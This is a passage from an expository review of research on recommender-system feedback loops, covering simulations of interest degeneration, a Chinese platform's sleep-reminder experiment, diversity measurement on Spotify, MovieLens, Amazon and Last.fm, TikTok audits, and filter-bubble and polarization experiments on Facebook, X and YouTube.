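
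Weak degeneracy requires only mild conditions for an item that the system keeps showing. Above some level of interest, there must always be a chance that interest rises further, and below that level, a chance that it falls further. Strong degeneracy also requires that interest change in steps of limited size and that, when interest is already extreme, the average step make it more extreme by at least some fixed amount.

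The difference matters for Jiang and colleagues' simulation, where δ lies between −0.01 and 0.01. When δ is negative, each click lowers interest, as with a joke that gets less funny each time. High interest then produces clicks that bring it back down. Jiang and colleagues state that interest goes to infinity for every item, but under their update rule this is true only where δ is positive. Items with a negative δ are degenerate only in the weak sense, and their degeneracy could take an extremely long time to notice.

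### Why an accurate recommender narrows fast

Jiang and colleagues simulated a user and 100 items. The system showed five items at each of 5,000 steps, and they repeated this 30 times for each of five algorithms. From the fastest degeneration to the slowest, these were:

| Algorithm | How it picks the five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Takes the items with the largest δ |
| Oracle | Knows the user's current interest in every item exactly and takes the highest |
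| Thompson sampling | For each item, draws a random guess that fits its click record so far, then takes the highest guesses |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Starts with items it has never shown, then takes the highest click rates after adding a bonus for items it has rarely shown |
| Random | Picks any five |

With every algorithm except Random, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

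The Oracle is the accurate greedy recommender that many engineers would like to build. It narrows quickly because it never shows an item to learn whether the user likes it. It shows only items the user is already likely to click on, and each click raises the user's interest in the item, so the Oracle keeps showing it. Thompson sampling and UCB have to learn the user's interests from clicks, so they sometimes show items that turn out to be dull, and they narrow more slowly as a result.

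But the Oracle came second. Jiang and colleagues argue that an accurate greedy recommender is the fastest of all only under what they call the surfacing assumption, which is that the items whose appeal grows fastest will eventually reach the top of the ranking. The Oracle and the Optimal Oracle then show the same items. In the simulation this didn't always happen. An item with a starting interest of 0.9 and a δ of 0.002 can stay in the top five while one that starts at 0.1 with a δ of 0.01 is never shown. The Oracle has exact information about the user's current interest in each item but none about how much that interest could grow.

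This is also why random exploration, the standard fix for missing data, can speed up degeneration. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the Oracle's ranking, the user's interests moved away from their starting point faster than with no noise. Occasional random showings let a fast-growing item overtake the slower ones, and the Oracle then kept showing it. More noise slowed degeneration again, because the system spread its showings over too many items to build up any one of them.

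The result also depends on a fixed set of items. When new items kept arriving at a steady rate, degeneration stopped under Random, UCB and Thompson sampling, but not under either Oracle. The model assumes that interest in one item doesn't affect interest in another, and that interest never fades by itself.

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, tested the last of these with a similar model in which every click raises interest. Random fluctuations in the user's interests did not stop the loop. But interest in an item can't grow forever if it sometimes resets because the user has had enough or moved on to something else. By their formula, if interest starts between −1 and 1 and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a full reset at each step, its expected value stays below about 5.

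Resets like these seem likely in real life. A programmer may care a lot about skipped refund tests in the week after a refund bug, and hardly at all a month later. Neither model uses data on real users' behaviour, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interest can't be observed directly. They prove that if clicks strengthen interest and nothing weakens it, accuracy won't protect the user. Other evidence is needed to find out how often clicks strengthen interest.

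### The sleep reminders that kept people up

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a large field experiment that comes close to testing both loops at once. A Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed.

From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform slightly changed the ranking for a random 10% of its users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to the score of every sleep reminder until one had appeared in the user's feed. The other 90% kept the normal ranking. Luo and colleagues drew 100,000 people from each group, all of them active on the first day. In the treated group, 18.5% received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

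The reminders backfired. During the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and their total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the treated users who never received a reminder. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Total use remained a little under 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

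Luo and colleagues attribute this to missing data. In their account, the platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any, and they had few chances to prove it wrong. Changing the recommendations also has a downside, so the system ignores small signs that it is mistaken. They call the range of evidence too weak to cause a change the "inaction zone."

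This example uses their rule with invented numbers. Suppose the system gives a user 10% celebrity content when 40% would suit them best, and it changes that share only if its estimate moves by more than 5 percentage points. Ordinary use produces so little evidence that the estimate moves only a tenth of the way toward the truth, or 3 points, so the share stays at 10%. Reactions to clips boosted by a campaign are more informative and move the estimate halfway, or 15 points, so the system raises the share to 25%. The new estimate remains after the campaign ends. They call this forced exploration.

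The rival explanations concern the viewers. They may have found the clips novel, or the clips may have persuaded them that late-night videos are fun, which would be Jiang's echo chamber. Luo and colleagues expect either effect to fade soon after the campaign and to be mostly limited to content like the clips. Instead, the extra use lasted for weeks, and the mix of content in people's feeds changed across many of the platform's 38 categories. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations going to games rose 3.9%, and the share going to books fell 2.4%. In general, the categories that gained most were those the platform was recommending to celebrity fans before the experiment.

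The clips might also have worked as advertising for celebrity content. To test this, Luo and colleagues looked at the share of recommended videos that people played, which rose in almost every category. If the clips had worked as advertising, the rise should have depended on how close a category was to celebrity content, but there was no significant relationship. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, did not change. That makes it less likely that the celebrities had simply made people like the platform more, though Luo and colleagues can't rule this out.

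The platform assigned users at random, so the campaign almost certainly raised late-night use. Luo and colleagues' explanation is less certain. Celebrity entertainment, the category with the supposedly hidden demand, gained only 0.6% in recommendation share after the campaign, far less than games. The feeds of users with a moderate amount of celebrity content changed most, as they predict, but the differences between these groups are not statistically significant. If people watch more gaming videos at 3 a.m. than at noon, anything that keeps them up later will also change the mix of videos they watch, even if the system has learned nothing new about them.

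The size of the effect is also hard to explain. If it came entirely from people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by 93%. Each of them got at most one boosted clip, out of about 400 recommended videos a day. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithm amplified a small change, because advertising usually needs more exposure than that to have lasting effects. But one reaction to one clip also gives an algorithm little to learn from. Pooling the reactions of all treated users would have given it more, but the control group's feeds should then have changed too. One good reaction may have led to a few more celebrity videos, which led to more reactions, and so on.

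*PIE* (2023) describes a design that could settle the matter. A four-week test on Facebook Watch, Facebook's video service, separated the effect of showing unfamiliar videos from the effect of learning from them. One group of users received exploratory videos, but the recommender did not learn from their reactions. Another group received no exploratory videos, but their recommender had learned from other people's reactions to them. Showing the videos without learning from them raised a measure of connections between users and creators by 0.55%. The Chinese platform could have boosted the reminders for some users while keeping their reactions out of its training data. If those users had stayed up just as late for weeks afterwards, hidden demand could not be the explanation.

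## How far recommendation narrows what people see

In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, every algorithm except random choice ended up showing the user the same five items out of 100. Measurements from real platforms show much less narrowing, and some show broadening. Researchers disagree partly because they study different systems, define "narrow" differently, and use different comparisons.

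### One person's variety and everybody's

Individual diversity is how varied one person's exposure or consumption is. Collective diversity is how varied the consumption of all users taken together is. One can rise while the other falls. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, illustrate this with four users and four items:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Items per person | Items in use overall |
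|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A | B | C | D | 1 | 4 |
| After | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B | 2 | 2 |

Moving from the top row to the bottom one doubles each person's variety and halves the group's. A shop could cause this change by recommending its two bestsellers to everybody. The opposite change could happen if a system worked out what each person liked best and showed them little else.

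Researchers measure collective diversity either by how evenly consumption spreads over the items or by how much people differ from one another. If every user divided their time equally among all the items, the first measure would be at its maximum and the second at zero. *T-RECS* (2021), a paper about software for simulating recommenders, surveyed 14 earlier simulations and found that each used its own metrics, so two studies can seem to contradict each other when both are right.

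### Narrower than what?

Suppose a listener played songs from ten genres in January. In June, after five months of personalized recommendations, the figure is seven. Whether that counts as narrowing depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Genres | The listener's seven genres are |
|---|---|---|
| The listener's own habits in January | 10 | Narrower by three |
| A chart playlist that is the same for everyone | 4 | Wider by three |
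| What the listener would have played in June without recommendations | 6 | Wider by one |

All three verdicts are correct. Comparing people with their own past mixes the effect of recommendations with everything else that changed, such as a new job that leaves less time for music. Comparing them with people on an unpersonalized feed shows what personalization adds, but a feed that is the same for everyone can be very narrow. Only the last row gives the effect of the recommendations, and nobody can observe it directly, because this listener did get recommendations. Researchers can estimate it by randomly assigning people to different versions of a platform, but the comparison group often gets some other kind of recommendation instead of none.

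Older media provide another baseline. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared people's listening histories on a music streaming service with the programming of popular French radio stations. Radio was usually more repetitive than the users' listening, but it often played more songs by less popular artists. Whether someone gains variety by switching from radio to streaming can therefore depend on how variety is measured.

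The same question applies to an adaptive report. If the programmer's agent has cut the morning report from eight parts to five, the report is narrower than it was last month, but the programmer may still learn more from it than they would have found in the log on their own.

### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of recommendations, starting from real records of what 1,021 people bought on Amazon and what 366 people played on Last.fm, a music site. On each simulated day, each simulated user picked as many items as the real person had bought or played that day.

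Barlacchi and colleagues simulated people who made some picks from a list of 20 recommendations and the rest on their own. The adoption rate is the chance that any given pick comes from the list, so at a rate of 0.2 about one pick in five does. The researchers tried rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 with eight recommenders. They retrained each recommender every month on what the simulated people had picked, which closed the feedback loop.

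They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if a person has bought every item in their history equally often and close to 1 if one item out of many accounts for nearly all their purchases, so a higher Gini means less diversity.

At the end of the two years, the Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations spread their listening more evenly, whichever recommender they used. On Amazon the differences were small, and with some recommenders individual diversity was slightly lower at moderate adoption rates. Collective diversity on Amazon generally fell as adoption rose. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. In one example, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced electrical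 outlet purchases by 86%.

Researchers call this combination of more varied individuals and a less varied group the diversity paradox. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) had reported it for Amazon as a result of the loop itself, driven mainly by medium and heavy buyers.

The 2026 paper also follows each simulation month by month, and here individual diversity falls at every adoption rate, on both Amazon and Last.fm. These invented scores, in which a higher number means more diversity, show how both findings can be true:

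| | Month 1 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows recommendations | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People follow them for 80% of picks | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Variety falls along each row. The adoption rate mostly affects the starting level and has little effect on how fast variety falls. In the last column, people who follow recommendations have more variety.

The results seem to fit better with the reading that recommendations made the simulated Last.fm users more varied, although Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop steadily narrows what people consume. Each row compares people with their own past. Diversity falls even at the zero rate, where nobody takes any recommendations, so recommendations can't be the reason it falls there. The gain appears in the last column, which isolates the recommender's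 effect by comparing people with what they would have chosen alone.

Diversity could fall without recommendations because of how the simulated people choose. When they pick alone, 40% of their options are items popular with everyone, 40% come from their own past choices and only 20% are new to them, so they build up habits.

Part of the decline may also come from the measure. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate the Gini over a person's consumption history, and it can rise as that history gets longer even if the person's habits stay the same. For example, someone who buys coffee twice a month and one new thing each month has a Gini of 0.17 after one month and 0.59 after a year.

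With SpectralCF on Last.fm, the gain from recommendations also involved very little discovery of new artists. Each artist had almost the same number of different listeners after two years as at the start. People had mostly spread their plays more evenly over artists they already listened to.

These results all come from simulations in which users follow recommendations at a fixed rate for two years. Real people are more likely to follow good recommendations, and they may stop if the list gets dull.

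### Becoming more alike without being better off

On Amazon, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between two people's purchases as adoption rose from zero to full. On Last.fm, where the simulation has far more artists than listeners, the overlap rose by at most about 15%.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) found a similar effect in an entirely simulated community of 100 users. At every step, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item, favouring those near the top of their recommendation list. The users' tastes never changed. The researchers compared recommenders trained only once with recommenders retrained at every step on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced.

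Chaney and colleagues found that more passes through the loop made users' behaviour more alike but did not make their choices more valuable to them. The users who got less value than others tended to be those whose behaviour had become more like other people's. Some similarity is harmless, because people with similar tastes should make similar choices. The study therefore included an ideal recommender that knows exactly what each item is worth to each user. *T-RECS* describes the harm as the similarity beyond what this ideal recommender would cause, and it reproduces the study's main results with new code.

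The simulation may make recommenders look less useful than they are, because its users are assumed to know, on average, 98% of what an item is worth to them before they choose it. That leaves little for a recommender to add. On a real platform, someone choosing between two unfamiliar podcasts knows far less.

### What happened on Spotify and MovieLens

Holtz and colleagues ran their experiment on Spotify for two weeks in 2019, with 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. Everyone saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" with ten suggestions. For about half, a model picked the podcasts based on their music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their age group, gender and country.

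| Measure | Change with personalized suggestions |
|---|---|
| Podcasts streamed per user | +28.9% |
| Users who streamed at least one podcast | +36.3% |
| Individual diversity, among people who streamed | −11.5% |
| Individual diversity, among all users | +21.2% |
| Differences between people's listening | +6.0% |

This is the reverse of the diversity paradox. Each listener kept to fewer kinds of podcast, and listeners differed more from one another.

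The two figures for individual diversity have opposite signs because someone who streams nothing has a diversity of zero. Personalization got many more people to listen, which raised the average over everybody. Holtz and colleagues therefore prefer the figure for people who streamed, but personalization affected who streamed, so that figure isn't strictly a causal effect. They also estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and diversity fell for them too. That makes real narrowing likely, though the estimate relies on further assumptions about who those people were.

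This measure of narrowing is still crude. Holtz and colleagues measured how listening was spread across 13 categories, and a show can belong to several. *World's Best Parents* has four category tags, so a person who plays nothing else gets a diversity score of 1.39, while someone who plays one comedy show and one true-crime show, each with a single tag, scores 0.69. If popular podcasts have more tags than niche ones, some of the 11.5% narrowing comes from how shows are tagged rather than what people heard. People who listened only because of the personalized shelf also streamed little, about 1.5 podcasts each.

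Spotify fixed the suggestions in advance and never updated them, so the experiment did not test a feedback loop. Most of the change came from the app's home page, where the shelf was. What people streamed from other parts of the app was only 3.3% less diverse. The effects shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared.

Holtz and colleagues contrast their results with those of Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar's field experiment on sales, in which recommendations reduced collective diversity and left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher. They suggest that the results differ because the studies used different algorithms, settings and measures. Lee and Hosanagar counted sales of individual products, while Holtz and colleagues looked mainly at categories. But Holtz and colleagues found that personalization spread listening more evenly over individual podcasts too, so the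 choice of measure can't explain the whole difference.

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) used a different baseline, the songs people chose themselves. It compared these with the songs that playlists and radio stations chose for the same person, using the listening of more than 100 million Spotify users in July 2019. For the vast majority, their own choices were more varied. People whose listening became more varied over the preceding year had also shifted from these playlists and stations toward their own collections.

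Anderson and colleagues don't claim that the recommendations caused this. Many people presumably choose a recommended playlist because they want an hour of similar songs. A uniform playlist can also make someone's listening more varied overall, as when a person who plays rock and folk adds a jazz station. And the category of songs chosen for the user includes playlists made by human editors. *Follow the guides* reports that editors' recommendations and algorithmic ones can push diversity in opposite directions, depending on the kind of listener, so an average over both may hide these differences.

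*Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014), an early study of the film recommendation site MovieLens, found only a small effect. It tracked users over time and measured how similar films were by comparing the tags people gave them. The films that the site recommended became slightly more alike. But the viewing of people who watched the recommended films narrowed less than other people's, and they gave their films better ratings.

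GroupLens' *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity* (2014), a blog post from the research group behind MovieLens, compared users who took recommendations both with their own past and with users who didn't take them, at the end of their rating histories. Both groups narrowed over time, but those who took recommendations stayed more varied. With only the first comparison, the researchers would probably have blamed the recommendations for the narrowing. The simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues shows the same pattern. The MovieLens evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment because people chose whether to follow the recommendations, and those who did may have been more curious about films to begin with.

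### How much of a TikTok feed follows known interests

On TikTok people mostly watch what the feed gives them, so its ranking determines more of what they see than a shelf of recommended podcasts does. Outsiders can't run experiments on the ranking, so they audit it by asking users to donate their viewing histories or by running automated accounts.

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, analysed the first thousand videos that 220 real users saw. They counted a video as exploiting a known interest if it matched the user's earlier behaviour, for example by sharing a hashtag with a recent video that the user liked or watched to the end. A little over half of the videos matched, but about 20% matched by chance when the researchers shuffled videos between users. They concluded that TikTok was exploiting known interests in 30 to 50% of videos.

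The remaining videos aren't necessarily exploration, since the system may have chosen a video with no matching hashtag because it predicted that the user would enjoy it. The share of matching videos levelled off after about the first hundred, which may be more useful evidence about narrowing. If the loop had kept narrowing recommendations towards people's interests, that share should have kept rising.

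Vombatkere and colleagues also found that the quarter of users with the most personalized feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the least personalized quarter. The comparison is partly circular. A video could count as personalized if it resembled one the user had liked, so users who liked more videos gave the method more chances to find a match.

Such findings may not last. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat this study and an earlier one with automated accounts. The work took about nine person-months because code was missing or incomplete and TikTok's website kept changing. When two accounts behaved identically, the hashtags in their feeds overlapped by only 10%, compared with 35% similarity in the earlier audit. An auditor might well attribute that 90% difference to personalization, although here it was only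 noise.

The earlier audits had found that following accounts influenced the feed most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos for longer had the most influence. But when they asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because TikTok didn't record those made through its website. The ranking system may therefore never have received them. Moving an account to another country made its feed almost entirely different by a strict measure, but by a lenient one the two feeds were still about 65% similar.

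Many of the same researchers then ran a longer audit. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) set up 68 accounts and had a language model decide which videos each account would watch, like and bookmark. Most accounts ran for about an hour a day for fifteen days. Each had an interest in the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and nearly all also watched any cooking videos that appeared.

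For accounts that started with an interest in both cooking and a polarizing topic, videos matching their interests quickly reached about 70% of the feed, and almost all of these were about cooking. Another 32 accounts, eight for each polarizing topic, started with an interest in that topic alone. Over the fifteen days, the eight climate accounts together got six climate videos, the vaccination accounts got 126 videos on their topic, and the flat-earth accounts got 735. Cooking came to dominate these feeds too. The politics accounts got 5,117 political videos. Videos matching their interests soon settled at 60 to 80% of their feeds, with cooking at about a quarter of all videos.

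So a feed can become both much narrower and less polarizing. The popularity of cooking explains some of this, but Pecher and colleagues point out that TikTok treated vaccines and US politics very differently, even though hashtags about both are very popular. TikTok may hold back topics that attract misinformation, but an outside audit can't confirm that.

Political accounts that started on one side mostly kept seeing that side. Four others, which watched both sides equally, got mostly left-leaning videos, and their share grew slightly over nine days in January 2026. Pecher and colleagues warn that this may reflect the news at the time. These results don't show whether such feeds change anyone's political attitudes.

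These feeds were more focused than those of the real users whom Vombatkere and colleagues studied. The two audits measured interest differently, but the accounts' behaviour probably explains more of the difference. Every day, they watched, liked and bookmarked every video on their one or two subjects and skipped everything else within two seconds. Few people are that consistent, so the audit is closer to a test of how far TikTok's feed can narrow than a measure of how narrow an ordinary user's feed is. Even so, on some days the politics accounts had stretches in which only about 20% of videos matched their interests, so the system was still exploring.

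### Direction and size

Whether recommendations narrow or broaden one person's consumption seems to depend largely on what they replace. The Spotify shelf replaced a list of popular podcasts with podcasts chosen for each listener, and individual listeners' range shrank while their differences from each other grew. A recommender that steers everybody to the bestsellers can broaden individual consumption while making people more alike, as SpectralCF did with coffee. The catalogue matters too. ItemKNN, which suggests items similar to those a person has already chosen, raised individual diversity sharply on Last.fm and changed it only modestly on Amazon.

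The studies of real people found small to moderate effects on individual diversity. Diversity fell by 11.5% among Spotify's new podcast listeners, by a crude measure, and fell slightly among MovieLens users. The most dramatic results come from simulations and from automated accounts with one or two interests.

Small effects could still add up over years, and none of the field studies rules that out. The Spotify experiment lasted two weeks and had no feedback loop. The MovieLens study covered a longer period but had no random assignment. The TikTok audits had no unpersonalized version of TikTok for comparison. The claim that feedback loops narrow people's consumption a little more every month therefore rests mainly on simulations. In the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, diversity falls about as fast when nobody follows the recommendations as when people do.

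## Filter bubbles and the dispute over their effect on beliefs

If a recommender narrows the range of podcasts that someone hears, they lose some variety. In politics, people worry that a narrower feed also changes what its readers believe. The activist Eli Pariser made this worry famous with the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, which warned of "invisible autopropaganda, indoctrinating us with our own ideas". The argument combines three claims:

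1. Personalization limits what people see.
2. The algorithm limits it more than people's own choices do.
3. The limited exposure changes what people believe.

A person can accept that feeds are one-sided without accepting that algorithms make them so or that they change people's beliefs. Someone who follows only conservatives will have a one-sided feed even without an algorithm, and someone who has read one side for years may still hold the opinions they started with.

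In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) analysed 40 empirical studies of filter bubbles and found that the studies examined three different phenomena. Some studies looked for the bubble in the recommender's output, such as the political diversity of the articles a news site recommends. Others looked at behaviour, such as the variety of things people click on. A third group looked for changes in what people want to see. The simulation by Jiang and colleagues belongs to this third group, although they call the effect an echo chamber.

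None of the three is quite the same as Pariser's last claim, because wanting more videos about guns is different from changing one's mind about gun control. Albert and colleagues also left out studies that mainly examined the consequences of a presumed filter bubble, so the experiments on political attitudes are largely a separate literature.

### Whose choices make a feed one-sided

Facebook feeds lean toward the reader's own side, but few come entirely from like-minded sources. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured this for all active adult users in the United States, about 231 million a month, in the summer of 2020. They used Facebook's own software to estimate the political leaning of users, pages and groups. For the median user, 50.4% of the feed came from like-minded sources and 14.7% came from the other side.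 About one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

These figures are based on who posted something, not what it said, so they include a like-minded cousin's holiday photos. Only about 7% of the median user's feed was about politics. The figures also don't settle the second claim, since people choose their own friends.

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic tried to settle that question in a 2015 study of Facebook. They found that the accounts people follow largely shape their feeds, even when an algorithm ranks the posts, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). But the 2015 study covered only the small minority of users who had described themselves as liberal or conservative on Facebook, and its data are more than ten years old.

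X allows a more direct comparison because in 2023 its users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of posts only from accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that each of several hundred people would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds. For Republicans and independents, the shares were 52.4% and 54.2%. So the accounts Democrats chose to follow gave them a more one-sided feed than the algorithm did. But the algorithm favoured activists from each reader's own side and cut posts by news organizations by more than half.

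On Facebook, the algorithm seems to have had the opposite effect on the political mix of content users saw. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 US election that gave some users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. These users saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences than users who kept the algorithmic feed.

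### Separating YouTube's algorithm from its viewers

Researchers studying YouTube have usually either recorded what real people watch or sent automated accounts to follow the recommendations. The recordings don't show what people would have watched without the recommendations, and the automated accounts have no preferences of their own. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods.

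They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large US panel, 93 of them from the group that watched the most far-right content. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Another always took the first video in the sidebar, a third picked at random from the sidebar, and a fourth picked at random from the homepage. The researchers calculated the viewer's own contribution as a difference:

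preference = partisanship of what the real person watched − partisanship of what the recommendations led to

On their scale, 0 is neutral and anything above 0.16 is far right. Suppose a viewer's next 60 videos average 0.20, and those watched by the account that followed the sidebar average 0.12. By this measure, the viewer's preference is the difference, 0.08, and relying on the sidebar alone would have made their viewing more moderate.

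Hosseinmardi and colleagues found this pattern. For centrist viewers, all four accounts watched similar videos. For people who watched more far-right content, the accounts that followed recommendations watched more moderate videos than the real person did, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. Watching several far-right videos in a row predicted more partisan viewing, but accounts with the same history that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the viewer did. The run therefore probably reflected a change in the viewer's interests.

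The study compares recommendations alone with the 60 videos a real viewer watched, which include recommended videos they chose as well as those they found through searches, subscriptions or links. It does not compare YouTube with and without recommendations. An account that picks at random from 30 suggestions will usually miss a single extreme video among them, while a committed viewer may go straight to it. A preference that a viewer brings to video 61 may also partly come from recommendations they followed years ago. The study is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing these viewers toward the extremes step by step, but it can't show where their tastes came from.

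In a second experiment, automated accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. After 30 to 40 of these, far-right content had disappeared from the sidebar. A few far-right videos remained on the homepage even after 90 centrist-history videos, and the homepage changed more slowly for accounts that had started with 120 far-right videos.

So YouTube does not lock people in if they change what they watch. But the accounts opened moderate videos whether or not YouTube had suggested them. Someone who only picks from the suggestions might need longer to change what YouTube suggests, because it gets little evidence about interests that its suggestions don't cover.

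These results apply to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content. The accounts also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues don't think this affected the recommendations much, but they can't rule it out.

### Making feeds less one-sided

To test the third claim, researchers have to change what people see and then ask what they think. Many of these studies measure affective polarization, which is hostility toward the opposing party, typically by asking people how warmly they feel toward each party and comparing the answers.

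During the 2020 US election, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran three such experiments. One was the switch to a chronological feed, which involved 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In another, Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed. The third removed most reshared posts, and CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* summarizes its results. Meta could not block publication of any of the findings.

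| Change to the feed | What happened to exposure | What happened to attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | More political and more untrustworthy content; on Facebook, less uncivil content | No significant change in polarization on issues or in affective polarization |
| Like-minded sources moved down | Their share fell from 53.7% to 36.2% | No measurable change on eight measures |
| Most reshared posts removed | Much less political news | No significant change in polarization, but less knowledge of the news |

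One of the researchers' hypotheses, which their results did not support, was that a chronological feed would reduce polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues comes closest to directly testing Pariser's worry. For three months, they reduced like-minded content for a random half of 23,377 people. On a typical day, someone in the control group saw 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while someone in the treated group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Sources without a clear leaning filled more of the freed space than sources from the other side did. The treated group reacted to the like-minded posts they still saw at a higher rate than the control group did.

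The researchers estimated effects on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, extreme political views and belief in false claims. Seven of the estimates were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight measures. The result held for liberals and conservatives, and regardless of how one-sided people's feeds had been to begin with.

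But the researchers only made feeds less one-sided. For ethical reasons, they decided against making them more one-sided, and they note that adding like-minded content might polarize people more than removing it would depolarize them.

### Making recommendations more slanted

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did make the change in that direction, although only for one sitting, in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. They recruited 8,883 people across four experiments, the first using videos on gun control and the other three using videos on the minimum wage.

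In the first three experiments, each person watched an opening video and then chose the next from four suggestions, up to five videos in all. For some people, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched. For others, the suggestions were split evenly between the two sides. The researchers asked about political attitudes a week before the session and again right after it.

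Their main measure ran from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 would result if, for example, 16% of people moved one step on every five-step question. Slanted suggestions mostly had no detectable effect on attitudes. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives with slanted suggestions ended up 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative.

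The fourth experiment tested a different theory, the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become more extreme over time. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. Which type they watched made no difference to their opinions, although almost 90% said they had learned something. Whether the series was liberal or conservative did have some effect on moderates' opinions, so the survey could detect persuasion when it happened.

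Liu and colleagues call their changes to the recommendations heavy-handed, but the changes had only a modest effect on what people watched. With slanted suggestions, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Each person made only four choices, so this comes to between a quarter and a half of one video. People watched for an average of 23 minutes. Few people would have expected that to change anyone's view of gun control.

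### Why switching an algorithm off can miss its effect

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. They paid people to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before and the rest the chronological one, so the study could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

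| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| **All policy and news attitudes combined** | **+0.12** | **+0.02** |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

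The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. On one of the questions behind these figures, 41% of the people who switched to the algorithm had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back to the left, which Gauthier and colleagues explain by the accounts people follow. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Among people who started with the algorithm, switching it off made almost no difference to the accounts they followed.

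Here is how that could work for one invented user, if every account posts equally often:

| Feed | Accounts followed | Conservative activists among them | Activists' share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, before | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Algorithmic | 55 | 10 | 20% |
| Chronological, afterwards | 55 | 10 | 18% |

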